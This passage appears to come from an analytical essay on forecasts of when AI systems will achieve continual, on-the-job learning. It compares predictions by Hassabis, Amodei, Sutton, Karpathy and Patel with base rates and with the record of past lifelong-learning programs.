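| Demis Hassabis | January 2026 | AGI, with every human cognitive ability | 5 to 10 years |
| Dario Amodei | February 2026 | One model that learns on the job | A "good chance" within one or two years |
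| Dario Amodei | February 2026 | An AI video editor as good after six months as a human one | About even odds on one to three years |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | 2 to 3 years |
| Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed | After founding Oak Lab | An agent that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts | No date in their published summary |

In the original essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into current models, but noted that seven years earlier OpenAI had only just released GPT-1. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) expected laboratories to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but expected human-level ability to come much later. Patel compared this to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers are still improving.

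The *AI 2027* contributor who replied under the June essay agrees with most of it but expects faster progress. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. The contributor argues that once AI can write code better than the best humans, research will speed up so much that an idea due in 2032 could arrive in 2028. In the scenario, learning improves without a single breakthrough. Developers train the AI further on recent work every week, then every day, until a better method replaces this routine.

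Another reply is that human learning at work may not be so different. People notice that something went well or badly and adjust, much as in reinforcement learning. On this view, AI systems are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example. Both weaknesses can be measured and are shrinking.

Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, gave the longest forecast in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Continual learning is only one of the gaps he lists, along with general intelligence and the ability to use a computer. He based the decade on intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions succeed and fail.

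Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks learning on the job may hardly be necessary. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he argues that training gives models far broader knowledge than any person has, and that a context window of a million tokens can hold what a person would take days or weeks to read. A new programmer may need six months to understand a company's code, but a model can read it all at the start of a session. Amodei considers longer context windows an engineering problem, and Anthropic is also working on a model that learns continually.

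Patel objects that code is an unusual case because a programmer's work leaves a complete written record, while an editor's sense of what an audience likes mostly goes unrecorded. Their disagreement probably depends mainly on how much of what a job teaches can be written down. If most of it can, longer inputs and better notes may be enough, and the early dates are plausible. If much of it can't, models need a different kind of learning, as Patel's saxophone student does.

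Demis Hassabis said in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026) that learning which changes the model over time "has not been cracked yet". He pointed to AlphaZero, which taught itself board games, as DeepMind's best earlier work on the problem, and wants to combine such methods with large language models. In January he thought AGI probably needed one or two more big ideas and was five to ten years away. By October his estimate was two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). Since he regards learning as almost the defining feature of AGI, his later estimate implies that continual learning will arrive by late 2029.

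Sutton, who won the Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, and Javed, a former student, left the AI company Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab in Toronto. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarizes their goal as a "trillion-parameter mind" that keeps learning on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent learned in advance will need constant updating. They therefore consider training on artificial data a big mistake.

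Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. There is little evidence for this so far, because the experiments by Dohare, Sutton and colleagues tested the ability to learn new things, not the retention of old skills.

Sutton's broader design, the OaK architecture, resembles Ring's agent of 1994. In Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), Sutton describes a system in which every component learns continually and keeps creating new abstractions. Notes by galtay, who attended a talk about it, list the steps with Sutton's estimate of progress on each. Some would be finished if researchers had continual deep learning, and for others there were "lots of ideas, but no specific proposal". The plan therefore depends on continual deep learning, a problem the field has not solved.

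Nearly all of these forecasts cover shorter periods than the old forecasts of human-level AI. Most predict results within ten years, well within the forecasters' careers, so the public will be able to check them.

The base rate also shows how much other evidence each forecast needs. Counting in calendar years, Laplace's rule gives a 3/35, or 9%, chance of success in the next three years. Amodei's roughly even odds would require evidence about eleven times as likely if success comes within three years as if it doesn't. Patel's even odds by 2032 required a factor of about four in 2025. Counting effort instead of calendar years lowers both factors a lot, and it explains part of why people who look at the same history disagree.

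### How far the old failures apply

The programs' goals tended to shrink once work began. DARPA's program started with a car that improves on snowy roads and ended with six simulated driving tasks, none involving snow. Cogitai went from machines that share knowledge to a service that learns one customer's decisions. If a company announces continual learning in the next few years, it may likewise mean something much narrower than Patel's video editor.

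Gains also tended to be limited to small tests. In Thrun's work, learning five objects helped with a sixth, but nobody showed that the method kept helping over hundreds. Tests of today's agents are also short, so it is unclear whether their gains would continue over longer periods. If a method needs a lot of engineering to go from a short test to long-term use, an early success is little help in predicting when it will be ready.

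The third reason, that projects ended with their funding, has lost much of its force now that customers pay for AI agents.

The growth in available money is also the strongest argument that the record is out of date. CALO cost about $150 million over five years. By Amodei's account, Anthropic began 2026 with revenue running at about $10 billion a year, more than sixty times that total. Only part of that revenue goes to research, and only part of the research addresses lifelong learning, but a single company could match CALO's entire budget without much difficulty.

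Patel thinks the way laboratories spend their money is evidence against early forecasts. They pay for large numbers of practice environments that teach models to use a browser or build a spreadsheet. Models that could learn on the job wouldn't need this training, so Patel infers that the laboratories don't expect such models soon. Amodei answers that the environments aren't meant to cover every skill. Early language models generalized poorly when trained on a narrow kind of text and better when trained on text from the whole web, and Amodei expects varied practice to have the same effect. Both accounts fit the spending, so it isn't strong evidence either way.

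A second argument is that the old programs lacked something they needed. Karpathy worked on Universe, an early OpenAI project in which agents tried to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agents started from almost nothing and rarely earned any reward, so they learned very little. Karpathy now thinks the project was far too early. Agents can do this kind of work today because developers build them on language models that can already interpret the pages. He thinks the field has tried to build complete agents too early several times.

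If lifelong learning is similar, the failures of CALO and CHILD are weak evidence about the present. A program that already understands English, offices and spreadsheets has much less to learn in its first week. Davidson's framework accounts for this by starting the count later, as in the 2020 rows of the earlier table. The objection is that any forecaster can explain away past failures by declaring a new era. Continual Learning Bench suggests that background knowledge isn't enough, since very knowledgeable models still overreacted to the latest result and misread patterns in their own experience.

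Long-stalled problems are sometimes solved suddenly. Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, as their example of a problem whose solution date nobody could predict. They thought its age hinted that a proof was not close. In 2012, Laplace's rule would have given a 14/168, or 8%, chance of a proof within 14 years. AI helped to prove it in November 2026. An 8% event is not shocking, and choosing an example because it happened exaggerates how often long-stalled problems are solved suddenly. But Laplace's rule considers only how long a problem has been open, so it could not have accounted for AI that can do mathematics.

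The proof also bears on Patel's December 2025 argument that it was very implausible for automated researchers to work out how to learn from experience while lacking a child's learning abilities. AI systems have now solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years, without learning on the job as people do. So a researcher apparently doesn't need to learn like a child to have an important new idea. Finding a new learning method may be harder, though, because testing one takes expensive experiments and checking a proof does not.

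### Who decides that it has happened

Even a dated forecast is hard to score if nobody has agreed on what would fulfill it. In 2023, Amodei predicted that within three years AI would be hard to tell from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel accepted in 2026 that this was right, but he was still unsatisfied because he had assumed that such a system would also automate much of white-collar work. Amodei also predicted in 2025 that AI would soon write 90% of code, and told Patel that this had happened at Anthropic and some other companies. Many people had taken the prediction to mean that companies would need 90% fewer programmers.

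Learning on the job invites the same confusion. Karpathy complained that agents lacked continual learning, explaining that "you can't just tell them something and they'll remember it." Agents with saved notes can now do this, at least for simple facts, so they meet the goal as Karpathy described it but not as Patel described it in his video editor example.

Sholto Douglas's prediction of a "satisfying" solution in 2026 has less than a month left to come true, and it is hard to score without a definition of "satisfying". The memory features in Claude Cowork and Codex could support it, but the best systems in Continual Learning Bench captured only about a quarter of the available improvement. Patel's prediction that laboratories would release something they called continual learning is only slightly easier to score, because companies choose the names of their own products.

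Companies that sell AI benefit from a generous definition of AGI. Kantrowitz reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI would like people to agree that AGI has already arrived, and that Hassabis objected to turning the word into a marketing term. Critics can also make the definition stricter. Patel admits that a person shown Google's Gemini 3 in 2020 would have expected it to automate half of knowledge work, and he defends raising the bar once it became clear that jobs require more than the model can do. Raising the bar this way is reasonable for learning about jobs, but it makes a forecast impossible to settle unless the forecaster sets the bar in advance.

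The base rate has the same weakness. It assumes no successes since 1995, which is reasonable only if the goal is demanding. If the goal is any lasting improvement from a system's own work, the Army tool that officers taught by demonstration in 2010 arguably met it, and the 14% would not apply.

A testable forecast would name a job, a period and a judge. For Patel's editor, the employer could hire a human and start an AI system on the same day, with the same access to past episodes. After six months, people who didn't know which was which would compare their work. The test should also include a copy of the AI system that hadn't done the six months of work. Otherwise, an upgrade to a stronger model in the fourth month could let the system pass without having learned anything at work.

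### Early signs of real progress

Some features of the earlier programs showed quite early whether there was progress behind the promise:

- Whether the developers compared the system with a copy that hadn't learned. RADAR's did, and the gain held up from one year to the next. NELL's huge total of stored beliefs revealed little about how well it read.
- What happened when engineers left it alone. The accuracy of NELL's new facts fell steadily in its first 67 days, years before anyone had to judge the whole project.
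- Who chose the test. Outside evaluators wrote the key parts of RADAR's. DARPA's later teams chose their own tasks, so their scores were a poor guide to any other setting.
- Whether anyone tested old skills again. Thrun never did. DARPA's later program required it, which exposed the heavy forgetting of Pennsylvania's first search robot.
- Whether people outside the project used it for their own work. Halfway through CALO, its assistant still worked in a partly simulated office. The Army's tool was far less ambitious, but officers used it in Iraq.
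- How the cost of each new lesson changed. NELL's cycles became several times slower, which was a warning that learning forever would eventually take too long.

Patel expects a flawed early version of continual learning well before a good one, because competition pushes laboratories to release new methods quickly. If so, outsiders will be able to apply these checks before laboratories make the harder claims. Oak Lab's 20-watt target is useful because it specifies power use, which the earlier programs hardly measured. A single agent that learns a long series of tasks and still does the first one well would be a more informative early result from Oak Lab.
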